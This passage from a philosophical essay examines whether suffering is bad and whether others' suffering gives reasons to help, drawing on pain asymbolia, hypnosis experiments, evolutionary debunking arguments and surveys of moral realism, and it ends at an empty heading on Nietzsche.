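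Reports from patients after drugs or surgery have similar limits. People with acute injuries often say after taking morphine that they still feel pain but no longer care about it. Some surgical patients say they have the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. These patients can usually describe their experiences better than Schilder's could, but they are comparing a present feeling with a remembered one. They may also have "the same sensation" without having the same experience overall. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, adds that philosophers have tended to misreport the effects of frontal lobotomy. The patients were generally not motivated to end their pain, but it is not clear that they were completely indifferent to it.

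Kahane also cites a patient with the opposite problem. After a different kind of brain damage, the patient reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He wanted to avoid it but could not describe its quality, intensity or exact location. If his report is accurate, unpleasantness can occur without any definite pain sensation. A single case cannot establish this, but together with asymbolia it suggests that the sensation and the unpleasantness are separate parts of ordinary pain.

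### Changing unpleasantness by suggestion

Experiments on healthy volunteers support the same division. *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation and Pain Affect* (Rainville 1998) summarises work in which people under hypnosis held a hand in water at 45 to 47.5 °C for a minute. Suggestions that the pain would be more unpleasant or less unpleasant changed their ratings of its unpleasantness but had little effect on their ratings of its intensity. Suggestions about its intensity changed both ratings.

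In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Rainville and his colleagues added brain scans that measured blood flow. All eight participants responded strongly to hypnosis, according to a later review, *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*. The researchers scanned them while they were alert, under hypnosis without any suggestion about pain, and under hypnosis with suggestions that the pain was more or less unpleasant. Pain produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal lobe, when the researchers suggested greater unpleasantness, and this activity rose and fell with the participants' ratings of unpleasantness. Activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes sensations from the body, did not change significantly. In a companion study, *Cortical representation of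 the sensory dimension of pain*, suggestions about the pain's intensity did change activity in the somatosensory cortex.

In *The effects of hypnotic suggestion on pain report*, Malone, Kurtz and Strube gave electric shocks to 45 highly hypnotisable volunteers, divided into three groups, who rated the shocks using 32 descriptions of pain. A suggestion of pain relief changed how intense the shocks seemed but not how unpleasant they were, while a suggestion of relaxation changed their unpleasantness but not their intensity. In Rainville's experiments, by contrast, a change in intensity also changed unpleasantness. The two teams used different kinds of pain and different suggestions, so it is hard to say whether changing the intensity of pain normally changes its unpleasantness.

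Highly hypnotisable people may partly report what they think the hypnotist wants to hear. The scans make it less likely that this explains the whole effect, although eight people is a small sample. The results are still fairly good evidence that people can find sensations of about the same intensity unpleasant to different degrees. Irwin Goldstein and Stuart Rachels have defended, in different ways, the view that pain is bad whether or not anyone dislikes it. The results count against this view, but only if the bad thing is supposed to be the bare sensation.

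The experiments do not separate unpleasantness from dislike. A volunteer who gives the hot water a lower rating for unpleasantness may mean that it feels less awful or that he minds it less, and he may not be able to tell which. The researchers also did not measure badness. Nearly everyone would assume that the less unpleasant minute was better, but both sides already accept this, so it does not favor either view.

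### Dislike as something people feel

Kahane accepts much of what Street says about undisliked pain. He assumes that people dislike the sensation of pain only contingently, and that it is not bad in itself when they do not dislike it. Many philosophers infer from this that pain is bad simply because people want it to stop. Kahane thinks they have overlooked the view that the bad thing is the whole state of having the sensation and disliking it, which he calls suffering.

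If the patient's reason to want relief comes from his present wish for the pain to stop, then a further wish for it to continue would compete with that wish on equal terms. This view also faces Parfit's objection about future agony. If suffering itself is bad, the further wish is irrational and the objection does not arise.

But this view looks mysterious if the sensation is harmless and dislike is an attitude people can have towards anything. Disliking a building does not create something bad in itself, so it is unclear why disliking a sensation would. Kahane answers that the dislike involved in suffering is necessarily something people feel. Desires and emotions such as fear can be part of what an experience is like without being sensations. Suffering can therefore be bad both because it includes dislike and because of how it feels, since the dislike is part of the feeling.

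Kahane's main argument is that nobody could have the same total experience as someone in excruciating pain and be enjoying it, or even be perfectly all right. If dislike were not part of the experience, someone should be able to do so. He also argues that people can be wrong about what they want, but that they cannot suffer without knowing it, or falsely believe that they are suffering, except perhaps in exceptional circumstances. This limit on error would be surprising if suffering depended on an attitude they did not feel. His view does not require one sensation that all suffering shares, which many people cannot find when they look for it. A burn and a bout of grief might both be unpleasant without feeling alike, just as red and blue are both colours though they look nothing alike.

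Lee reaches a similar conclusion by asking how the hurtfulness of a pain is related to people's dislike of it. He considers three options:

- People dislike pain because it hurts. If their dislike makes it bad, its hurting still explains its badness, by way of the dislike.
- Pain hurts because people dislike it. Its hurting can still explain its badness, because finding out what causes a fact does not stop that fact from explaining others.
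- Hurting and being disliked are independent, and only the dislike makes pain bad.

Lee thinks that only the third option threatens his view that facts about what pain is like entail that it is bad. To test it, he considers someone whose total experience is exactly like the most painful one you have ever had, but who does not dislike it. He finds this very hard to imagine, and harder still to believe that the experience would not be bad for that person.

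This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that dislike has no effect on what an experience is like, but Street doesn't think that. She allows that a sensation and a person's reaction to it may merge so completely that introspection cannot separate them. If they do, she can agree that the person in Lee's example is impossible, because the experience already contains the dislike. She could also accept Lee's second option and say that the badness ultimately comes from an attitude. Lee uses "explains" to mean "entails", so the first option implies that everyone who has an experience that hurts dislikes it, but some ordinary pains seem to be exceptions.

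### Pains that people enjoy or ignore

*The badness of pain* (Bradford 2020) discusses many such exceptions. People enjoy very spicy food, deep massages, freezing lakes and hard exercise. Bradford thinks that in many of these cases it is wrong to say that people put up with a bad pain for the sake of some other pleasure that outweighs it. People who love spicy food want the burning itself, and they are disappointed if the dish is too mild. Other pains are merely routine. Bradford's hands ached from typing the paper, and the ache was unpleasant, but Bradford did not mind it.

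Bradford proposes that a pain is bad because it is unpleasant, but that certain attitudes can cancel the badness. A burn is bad for a patient who has no attitude towards its unpleasantness, but not for one who welcomes the unpleasantness, as a diner does with the burn of a chilli. On a simple attitude theory, by contrast, a pain is harmless unless the person feeling it dislikes it. Bradford's view fits the natural thought that a burn is bad because it hurts, and it also explains why the chilli does not harm the diner.

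The view gives realists a new answer to the first half of Street's dilemma. They can say that the man on the miracle drug has a kind of pain that is normally bad, but that his enjoyment has cancelled its badness, so he is not making a mistake. This answer makes the value of his pain depend partly on his attitude, since the pain would be bad if he did not enjoy it. Realists can accept this, just as they can accept that breaking a promise is permissible if the other person has released you from it. But the rule about which attitudes cancel the badness of which pains would have to hold whatever anyone thought of it.

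Bramble objects that Bradford has the explanation backwards. Bad things merit dislike, so someone who stops minding a pain while it is still bad for him is responding wrongly, and it would be odd if that response removed the badness. Adults who don't mind an injection seem to have recognised that it was never worth minding. Bramble also points out that grief and guilt can still harm someone who is indifferent to them, and that the indifference may show that the person can no longer cope. This second objection seems stronger. Bradford could reply that only some kinds of acceptance cancel the badness, but would then need to say which.

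Bramble's own explanation is that a pain is not bad in itself when it feels just like pains the person has already had, though it can still do harm by distracting or depressing him. On this view, frequent flyers who no longer mind turbulence have recognised that it adds nothing new to their lives. This explains some indifference, but it has a very implausible consequence. If a burn patient's dressings are changed every day, and Tuesday's agony feels exactly like Monday's, then Tuesday's agony is not bad in itself. Bramble warns that people who find this hard to believe may be imagining that the later pain has grown worse or brought despair with it. Even allowing for that, Tuesday's agony seems bad in itself.

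Whichever explanation is right, enjoyed pains count against the claim that every painful sensation is bad for whoever has it. The diner and someone with a chemical burn might feel the same sensation but have very different experiences.

### Badness as part of what pain is

In *Bad by Nature*, Massin rejects an assumption that most of these philosophers share, that people can say what pain is before asking why it is bad. He defines a pain as an episode in someone's body that is bad in itself for that person, to some degree and in a particular way. His main argument is that people do not experience a pain's badness as something separate from its painfulness. If experience is a good guide to what pain is, the two are the same. This would also explain what the pains of a frozen foot and a sunburned back have in common, even though they hardly feel alike.

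On this account, suffering is distinct from pain and is the emotion that pain merits, much as danger merits fear. People who enjoy a pain or feel indifferent to it are responding incorrectly. Massin can therefore believe patients with asymbolia who say that something hurts. They feel pain and feel that it is bad, but fail to suffer from it. People with phantom limbs have the opposite problem, because they suffer from a pain in a limb that no longer exists.

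Massin's account avoids Street's second conclusion, since dislike is not part of what makes pain bad, but it leads to her first. He has to say that the man who enjoys the sensation in his broken leg is responding incorrectly to something bad. His argument from experience does little to make this easier to believe, because it relies on how pains *typically* feel, and the man's sensation no longer feels that way to him. The account also supports a claim about pain more directly than it supports the badness claim. Someone who suffers terribly from a phantom limb has no pain in Massin's sense, but most people would say that his suffering is bad even though nothing is wrong in the missing limb. Massin would need a further argument to show that it is bad, since an emotion can be appropriate or mistaken without being bad in itself.

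### What further findings could settle

Researchers could ask patients with asymbolia, patients on morphine and people eating chillies how unpleasant a sensation feels and, separately, how much they want it to stop. The hypnosis experiments did not separate these questions. If many people reported severe unpleasantness but no wish for it to end, and their brain activity matched that of ordinary sufferers, this would be evidence against Kahane's view that felt dislike is what makes an experience unpleasant. It would also make Lee's third option much more credible. If the two answers always rose and fell together, that would support Kahane's view and fit Street's condition on what counts as pain. If a drug removed the wish for a pain to stop before the unpleasantness faded, the wish would probably be helping to cause the unpleasantness.

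None of these results would show whether the pains were bad. If a patient felt severe unpleasantness and did not mind it, Massin would say that something bad was happening to the patient and that he was failing to respond to it. Bradford could say that the patient's attitude had cancelled the badness, and Street could say that the unpleasantness had never been bad. All three could accept the same ratings and scans, just as realists and anti-realists can agree on every measurement of an ordinary burn.

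## Whether evolution undermines belief in either claim

Nearly everyone believes that a burn is bad, though none of those ratings or scans could show whether it is. Street points out a simple biological explanation for the belief, which is that animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. This explanation works equally well whether or not burns are bad, so some philosophers conclude that the belief has no justification. Others use the same kind of argument selectively, to discredit partiality but not universal benevolence.

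Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, illustrates how a debunking argument can work even when nobody knows the truth. Suppose a man says that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the oceans, and we learn that he took the number from the US trade deficit. We can tell that he has no good reason for his belief without counting the fish. He might still be right by luck, so the discovery removes the belief's justification without showing that it is false.

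### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street starts from value judgements found in almost every society. People think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return favours, and that they have reason to shun or punish anyone who deliberately harms them. Hardly anyone accepts the opposite judgements, for example that a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Creatures who lived by these opposites would soon have died out. Chimpanzees, which groom and share food with those that have helped them, seem to feel some of the same inclinations.

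On Street's account, people inherit tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, which are more basic than judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". These tendencies influence the judgements people later put into words. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the presence of other men's children called for killing them, and human morality would presumably look very different. Street admits that the details are speculative, so her conclusion depends on the general outline being right.

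If it is, a moral realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. One answer is that they are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would reach Bermuda only by luck. People could have made a vast number of different judgements about what is good, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the judgements that helped their ancestors to reproduce were also the true ones.

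A realist may reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But people always assess one value judgement in light of others. If natural selection distorted most of the judgements they started with, the judgements they use to make corrections are mostly distorted too.

The realist's other answer is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with others. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which value judgements work somewhat like reflexes. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove, and the judgement that a favour calls for a favour in return tends to make a person return it. Each links a circumstance to a useful response, and the judgement does so whether or not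 it is true.

The adaptive link account is simpler than the tracking account, because it needs only useful behaviour and not moral truths as well. It is also clearer, since it is hard to see how failing to notice a non-natural moral truth could harm an animal the way failing to notice a predator does. And it explains judgements that many people now reject, such as the judgement that outsiders matter less than one's own group. Favouring one's own group probably helped people's ancestors to reproduce. The tracking account can't explain why people are so prone to this bias, unless outsiders really do matter less.

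This argument is convincing against non-naturalists who think that moral facts cause nothing. Naturalists can reply that if badness is just unpleasantness, as Hewitt thinks, there is no great mystery about how animals came to notice it. Street answers that the same dilemma applies to the judgment about *which* natural fact badness is, because people can make that judgment only by relying on their existing values, which natural selection shaped. Hewitt therefore can't support her theory just by pointing out how intuitive it seems, though this doesn't show that she is wrong.

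Street escapes the dilemma by giving up realism. On her constructivist view, truths about a person's reasons depend on that person's attitudes, wherever those attitudes came from. Shafer-Landau points out that constructivists still have to know which rule derives the truths from the attitudes, and that Street does not consider whether evolution influenced her preference for one rule over another. If constructivists can discover their rule by reasoning, realists can hope to discover moral truths in the same way.

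### Whether universal benevolence is immune

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) build on that hope. They accept that evolution explains many moral beliefs, such as the belief that sex between consenting adult siblings is wrong, and that this undermines the justification for those beliefs, but they think universal benevolence is different. In *La réponse naturelle*, Aubé Beaudoin (2015) reviews the usual evolutionary explanations of unselfish behaviour. Caring for relatives helps to spread shared genes, helping people who can help in return benefits the helper, and loyalty to a group can help the group to survive. None of these mechanisms would lead anyone to give a stranger's good as much weight as their own.

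De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people came to believe in universal benevolence by reasoning. Natural selection favoured the ability to reason because it helped our ancestors solve practical problems. Once people had it, they could also recognise truths that did not help them survive, and evolution could not easily remove those insights without removing the rest of the ability. Street, who had anticipated proposals of this sort, doubts that a specialised ability to grasp moral truths could have arisen as a by-product of something unrelated, any more than the human eye could have. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that the ability is not specialised, since people also use reason to grasp mathematical truths.

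De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree with Sidgwick that benevolence is self-evident, and don't present it as an extension of people's narrower concern for their relatives. Aubé Beaudoin repeats an example of Guy Kahane's that shows why presenting it that way would be risky. Suppose a madman is counting the blades of grass in his own yard. The boundary of the yard is arbitrary, but that is hardly a reason for him to count the rest of the grass in the world. De Lazari-Radek and Singer trust an intuition if it seems self-evident on careful reflection, other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and nobody can explain it as the product of evolution or of another process unconnected with truth. They think evolution can explain the appeal of egoism, so they resolve Sidgwick's dualism in favour of benevolence.

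The argument would also discredit many objections to utilitarianism. *Evolution and utilitarianism* (Jaquet, 2018) mentions the beliefs that people have special duties to their relatives and that it is wrong to push a man to his death to save several others. If evolution produced these beliefs whether or not they were true, utilitarians need not worry about contradicting them.

Egoism, however, is an odd target for de Lazari-Radek and Singer's evolutionary argument. Natural selection may well explain why people think they have reason to look after themselves, but believers in universal benevolence think so too. Egoists add that people have reason to promote *only* their own good. Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) notes that someone who lived by that rule in a small, close-knit community would probably have left few descendants. If anything, evolution explains why most people reject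 egoism. Crisp's *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), which shares its title with de Lazari-Radek and Singer's article, also contrasts vulnerable egoistic reasons with more stable utilitarian ones, but it relies on assumptions about personal identity as well as on evolution. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument works better against ordinary partiality, which evolution explains more easily.

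Belief in universal benevolence may also be open to debunking. Shafer-Landau suggests, on the debunkers' behalf, that useful dispositions to sympathy and reciprocity might have produced a concern for strangers that was not itself useful. He adds that debunkers must support each such explanation separately, and that no evidence could count against them if they insist that evolution must lie behind every moral belief. Kahane is equally wary of "just not so stories", which claim that evolution could never explain a certain belief, often one the speaker holds.

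Even if universal benevolence is immune to the evolutionary objection, that removes only one objection to it. People can arrive by mistake at beliefs that no biologist would predict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's positive case still rests on self-evidence and on agreement among careful thinkers, but Ross and Broad, who were careful thinkers, rejected the principle.

### Kahane's counter-dilemma

Kahane grants, for the sake of argument, that evolution explains partiality but not universal benevolence. He objects that, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit, benevolence is empty without some account of what is good or bad for people. They need the further belief that pain is bad, which is one of the easiest beliefs to explain by evolution and requires no speculation about the origins of reason. If a belief loses its justification whenever natural selection explains it, the badness claim is at least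 as vulnerable as partiality.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated this problem and replied that if evolution could explain every theory of well-being, no theory would have an advantage over the others, and one of them might still be true. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is so great. If they discover that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them, they should stop assuming that he has any great qualities, rather than go back to arguing about which ones he has. Similarly, if evolution discredited every belief about what is good for people, universal benevolence would survive but have nothing to apply to. In that case, Kahane remarks, "the Cosmos of Duty is utterly empty", rather than chaotic as Sidgwick had feared.

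Some beliefs about well-being would probably survive the evolutionary argument, which may be worse for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Evolution does not readily explain the belief that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. Jaquet adds the masochist's belief that pain is good. By de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own standards, that belief would be better justified than the belief that pain is bad. They could reject this result by insisting that suffering must be bad, but Singer has spent much of his career criticising people who hold on to their intuitions in this way.

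Partiality is also hard to explain separately from beliefs about well-being. A tendency to put family first would have been of little use to someone who had no idea what was good for their family. Natural selection must therefore have favoured partial concern together with some core beliefs about pain, pleasure and death. So de Lazari-Radek and Singer's explanation of partiality already assumes that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad.

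Kahane considers several ways to defend that belief. The table shows what would follow from each defense if it worked, still assuming that evolution does not explain universal benevolence.

| Defence of the belief that suffering is bad | Badness claim | Universal benevolence | Partiality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None: accept debunking throughout | Lost | Survives, but gives no guidance | Lost |
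| Deny that evolution explains the belief | Saved | Survives | Saved, since the evolutionary explanation of it is no better |
| Say that reason confirms the belief independently | Saved | Survives | Saved, since many people say the same of partiality |
| Rely on the conviction that suffering is bad | Saved | Survives | Saved, since convictions about it are also strong |
| Give up realism | Saved | Very hard to defend | Saved |
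| Say that the belief is true by definition | Saved | Survives | Lost |
| Say that introspection reveals the badness | Saved | Survives | Lost |

If de Lazari-Radek and Singer say that partiality seems reasonable on reflection only because evolution made it seem so, an opponent can say the same about the badness of pain. If we give up realism, as Street's constructivism does, the evolutionary origin of both beliefs no longer undermines them, but little support remains for complete impartiality. Kahane suspects that many people, perhaps including de Lazari-Radek and Singer, would rather give up realism and universal benevolence than the claim that suffering is bad.

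Evolutionary arguments affect the weak principle of altruism much as they affect partiality. A parent who puts their own child first can still think that a stranger's burn gives them some reason to help, and sympathy may explain both attitudes. A defence that lets people keep their partial convictions will usually let them keep the weak principle too.

The appeals to definition and introspection would resolve the dilemma, because they would protect the badness claim without protecting partiality. Kahane rejects the appeal to definition because people can intelligibly deny that pain is bad, and because a linguistic convention could hardly make pain so horrible. He answers the appeal to introspection by distinguishing knowing what a pain is like from knowing that it is bad. Evolution casts no doubt on people's knowledge of how their pains feel. But it explains why people in pain are strongly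 disposed to believe that the pain is bad, so they can't be confident that the belief comes from introspection.

### Whether people evolved to hate pain

In their 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer deny that natural selection favoured the belief that pain is bad. Jaquet quotes their reason: "The way pleasure and pain feel is already sufficiently motivating." Someone who already hates burns doesn't also need to believe that pain is bad to be motivated to avoid them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer contrast this belief with the belief that incest is wrong, which restrains people who feel tempted.

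Jaquet doubts the contrast. Most people find incest disgusting and hardly need the belief that it is wrong, while masochists and ascetics show that the feel of pain and pleasure does not always lead people to avoid one and seek the other. Jaquet also points out that the belief that pain is bad could be a by-product of an aversion to pain that natural selection might have given people. The belief's origin would then still have nothing to do with its truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer do not beg the question, but they answer only the claim that evolution favoured the belief directly, and debunkers don't need that claim.

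Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, also thinks that the belief would add little to an existing aversion to pain. It might even do harm, by making people concentrate on relieving their own pain when their relatives needed them. Bramble therefore asks where the aversion came from. On the usual account, injuries already hurt, and natural selection weeded out animals that did not mind the pain. Bramble suggests instead that every creature that could feel pain may have hated it from the start, but that injuries did not hurt until a random mutation made them painful for some animals. Because these animals hated the feeling, they would have avoided injury better than their rivals and left more offspring.

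If this is what happened, natural selection explains why burns hurt but not why animals hate pain. A realist could explain the hatred by saying that pain really is bad, and so obviously bad that even simple creatures notice it. Or its badness might cause them to hate it without their noticing that it is bad.

A reviewer suggested to Bramble that the painfulness of injuries and the hatred of pain might have evolved together. Evolving one feeling that accompanies many kinds of damage, and one aversion to that feeling, is simpler than evolving a separate aversion to each danger. Evolution would then explain the hatred. Bramble replies that if the only function of pain were to be hated, any feeling would have done. But pain seems to merit hatred, rather than being an arbitrary feeling that people happen to hate.

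The idea that hatred of pain came first does not beg the question, and good evidence for it would be a serious problem for debunkers. Bramble's reason for preferring it to joint evolution is weaker. Debunkers already expect people to feel that pain merits hatred, so using that feeling as evidence comes close to assuming that it is accurate. Pain may also seem hateful by nature because felt dislike is part of what suffering is like, as Kahane argues elsewhere. An experience without the dislike would then feel different, whether or not anything merits hatred.

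### Assuming that pain is bad

Knut Skarsaune accepts that evolution explains the belief that pain is bad, and argues that this is compatible with realism. Kahane summarises the argument. If pain is bad, natural selection has disposed people to believe something true, even though it did not favour the belief *because* it was true. If pain is not bad, people are deeply mistaken about value, but they would be just as mistaken if nobody had thought of evolution. Realists can accept that possibility, because they never claimed that people could not be badly wrong about what is good.

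Skarsaune's argument defends realism without begging the question, because it covers both the case where pain is bad and the case where it is not. But it does not defend the badness claim. Someone who wonders whether pain is bad learns only that if it is, their belief is true. A bigot could argue in the same way that if outsiders matter less, evolution has led him to the truth. To defend the badness claim, a realist has to add that people may keep believing that pain is bad while they consider the evolutionary challenge.

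Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, discusses two arguments for letting realists rely on moral assumptions when they answer debunkers. Parfit imagines a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumptions about what time it is. Nobody could meet the demand, but that doesn't show that the clock is wrong. Some defenders of realism add that a similar demand would discredit perception and mathematics. Katia Vavova argues that debunkers make a moral assumption of their own, namely that true moral beliefs and adaptive ones are not the same. If debunkers may assume this, realists may assume that pain is bad. If neither side may assume anything about morality, debunkers cannot show that evolution has misled anyone.

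Katzke replies that debunkers can leave that assumption to the realists. Nearly all realists think morality is about more than reproduction, so a debunker can try to show that their view undermines itself. This reply has some force against realism as a whole, but less against the badness claim. A realist can think that true and adaptive beliefs often differ but coincide in the case of pain. However, she has to rely on her convictions to say where they coincide, and a parent may be just as convinced that they coincide in the case of children. If strong convictions count, evolutionary arguments no longer favor universal benevolence over partiality.

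Lee offers a more selective reply. He says a debunking argument works only if one can at least conceive of the relevant facts being different. The debunker imagines that pain is not bad and points out that people would have believed it was bad anyway. Lee thinks this comparison makes no sense, because what a burn is like entails that it is bad, so nobody can coherently conceive of an experience that feels exactly like a burn and is not bad.

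Believers in partiality cannot easily use this reply. They might say that basic moral truths are necessary, so parents could not have failed to owe more to their own children. But Lee's reply requires the stronger claim that the opposite is inconceivable. Utilitarians can easily conceive that a child's being one's own is in itself no reason to favour the child, and egoists can equally conceive that universal benevolence is false. If Lee is right, the badness claim is safe from debunking and partiality may not be, which is the combination that de Lazari-Radek and Singer want.

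Lee claims only that debunkers must use premises that people with his view already reject. That is a fair point about the burden of argument, but it gives the undecided no new reason to accept his view, which nihilists dispute. A debunker can also ask why a burn whose pain isn't bad seems inconceivable to anyone. Creatures that hated pain as much as people do would probably find it hard to conceive that pain was not bad, whether or not it was. So Lee's reply to debunking is only about as strong as his argument from the skillet example.

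### Making well-being subjective and morality objective

Jaquet tries to save both the badness of pain and universal benevolence by questioning an assumption behind Kahane's dilemma, that either all value depends on attitudes or none does. On Jaquet's hybrid view, what is good or bad *for* a person depends on that person's attitudes, but what people morally ought to do does not. The neighbour's burn is bad for him because he dislikes it, even though evolution gave him the dislike. The patient ought to give that burn as much weight as his own, whatever he feels about it, and he can know this by reasoning. Beliefs about special duties to one's family are moral beliefs that evolution explains, so they remain open to debunking.

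This could seem like a convenient invention, since nobody could rescue religious faith from an evolutionary explanation by declaring that religious truths depend on believers' attitudes. Jaquet replies that there are independent reasons to think well-being is subjective. Peter Railton called it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that something could be good for a person who, even if rational and aware, would find nothing attractive in it. Jaquet also observes that we would have to know about the murderer Charles Manson's mind to know whether his life was good *for him*, but would not have to know about it in the same way to see that what he did was wrong.

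It is harder to protect the general principle that whatever satisfies a person's desires is good for that person. The principle does not depend on anyone's desires, so a debunker can ask how people came to believe it. Jaquet thinks that evolution probably did not favour this belief directly. Someone who already wants food gains little from also wanting their desires satisfied, and satisfying some desires, such as a desire for a best friend's partner, may do more harm than good. According to Jaquet, people first believed that particular things they wanted, such as pleasure and health, were good, and then generalised. But evolution shaped those particular beliefs, so belief in the general principle may be a by-product of evolution. Jaquet accused de Lazari-Radek and Singer of overlooking this possibility.

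The hybrid view also supports only the personal reading of the badness claim. On this view, the burn is bad for the neighbour because he dislikes it, which does not settle whether his dislike matters to anyone else. According to universal benevolence, his good matters as much as the patient's, but as Davies noted about Sidgwick's axiom, that could be true because neither matters at all. Jaquet can therefore give the patient a reason to reach for the call button only if the patient can see by reason alone that what is bad for his neighbour matters.

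## How widely the claims are shared and what agreement shows

If the patient can tell by reason alone that his neighbour's burn matters, other people who reason carefully should be able to tell too. Agreement would then be some evidence for the principle of altruism, and informed dissent would be evidence against it. The same goes for the claim that suffering is bad. But the best-known surveys are about whether moral claims are objective, not whether suffering is bad.

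### Surveys of philosophers

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey from late 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 of them (23 per cent) completed it. Of those who answered the question on metaethics, 62.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1 per cent anti-realism. About a thousand also answered a more detailed question, on which they could choose more than one view:

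| View of morality | Accept or lean towards |
| --- | --- |
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% |
| Error theory | 5.3% |

These figures are weak evidence of whether philosophers think the pain of a burn is bad. A realist could reject both the badness claim and the principle of altruism, and a constructivist such as Street can accept that her own pain is bad. None of the survey's 100 questions was directly about either claim. On well-being, only 12.7 per cent favoured hedonism or a similar view, but the 53.2 per cent who favoured a list of several goods can still count suffering as bad.

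Some answers do bear on universal benevolence. Only 30.6 per cent favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes Sidgwick's utilitarianism, and 22 per cent would push a man off a bridge to save five others, while 56 per cent would not. Most of these philosophers evidently don't think the greatest total good settles what to do, though someone could believe that all six lives matter equally and still think it wrong to kill.

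### Surveys of other people

*The psychology of meta-ethics* (Goodwin and Darley, 2008) reports three experiments on whether ordinary people treat their moral beliefs as facts or opinions. Participants who agreed with a statement, for example that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad, learned that someone else disagreed. They could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was, that they might be mistaken themselves, or "other". Goodwin and Darley concluded that many people see their core moral beliefs as objectively true.

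The answers were more mixed than that suggests. In their review, *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Pölzler and the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright point out that Goodwin and Darley themselves interpreted almost 30 per cent of answers to this question as subjectivist. They interpreted almost half the answers to another question, which asked whether a statement was true, false or an opinion, the same way. Most participants treated the claim about bank robbery as objective and a claim about stem cell research as not objective. In *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* (2016), Pölzler argues that this study and three other early ones show that people are realists about some moral issues and anti-realists about others.

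The questions also had faults. Goodwin and Darley counted "I might be mistaken" as a subjectivist answer, but a modest realist would say the same. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright 2019) lists ten such problems with earlier studies. Some studies offered no suitable answer to people who think that all moral claims are false, or that they only express feelings. Others confused the question of whether there is a moral truth with the question of whether anyone knows it.

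For their own study they surveyed 172 people, some paid online workers and the rest students at an American college. They first explained the difference between making a moral judgement and describing what morality is, and tested whether participants understood it. They excluded 55 people, mainly for careless work, and analysed the other 117 people's answers. Participants said, for instance, whether morality is most like science, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition or exclamations such as "Yeah!". They also interpreted disagreements about particular moral statements. Of the answers about morality in general, 77 per cent were anti-realist, compared with 89 per cent of those about particular statements. The most popular views were that moral truth depends on one's culture or on oneself.

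These percentages are probably too high. Several tasks offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones, so random choices would have been anti-realist two times out of three. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge the imbalance, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because they tried to screen out careless participants and, in a separate study, people gave mostly realist answers about scientific statements. The questions were also hard. Only 35 per cent of the students sorted all 14 practice sentences correctly at the first attempt. The totals also depend on how one classifies people who think that God decides what is right. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* counts them as realists, but the review counts them as anti-realists, which raises the two figures to 87 and 92 per cent.

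Two of the statements relate closely to suffering and altruism. For the statement that men who violently punish their children are cruel, 28 per cent of answers were realist, the highest share for any statement. The share was 13 per cent for a version of the golden rule, that it is good to treat others as one would like to be treated. The review reports a similar pattern elsewhere, with people treating claims about harmful acts as more objective than claims about harmless ones. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, studied disagreements with an alien about a harmful action. When they changed the design, including how well the alien could understand the action, they found high rates of objectivism. People may well be more realist about cruelty than about most moral questions, but the figure depends so much on the method that quoting a single one would be unwise.

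Some realists argue that because morality seems objective to ordinary people, we should presume that it is. These studies weaken that argument by making it doubtful that morality seems objective to most people. They do not count against the badness claim itself, since a participant who thinks cruelty is wrong only because her culture condemns it still thinks it is wrong.

### Disliking pain, helping relatives and caring about everyone

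When people say that "everyone agrees" about suffering and altruism, they may mean that everyone dislikes suffering, that everyone approves of helping relatives and allies, or that everyone accepts impartial altruism.

The evidence that people dislike their own suffering is overwhelming. The apparent exceptions, such as patients with asymbolia or on morphine, may not be suffering. The agreement is partly a matter of definition, since Parfit and Kahane both count an experience as suffering only if the person dislikes it. But disliking a burn is different from believing that it is bad in itself, since a dog also dislikes burns and presumably has no beliefs about their value.

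The best evidence about helping relatives and allies comes from anthropology. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues published a study of the ethnographic records of 60 societies. They looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, helping one's group and returning favours. The judgements they found were almost always favourable, in every region of the world. This is good evidence that people nearly everywhere think they should help *some* others. That belief falls short of even the weak principle of altruism, because the man in the next bed may be neither a relative nor an ally. People may also help their relatives out of loyalty or for the sake of the family's honour, without thinking that a relative's good is itself a reason to help.

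These studies don't show wide agreement on impartial altruism. A society can praise people who help their own group and still be indifferent to outsiders, or raid them. Philosophers' answers about consequentialism and the man on the bridge suggest that only a minority of them accept the strongest form of the principle.

### Nietzsche on suffering

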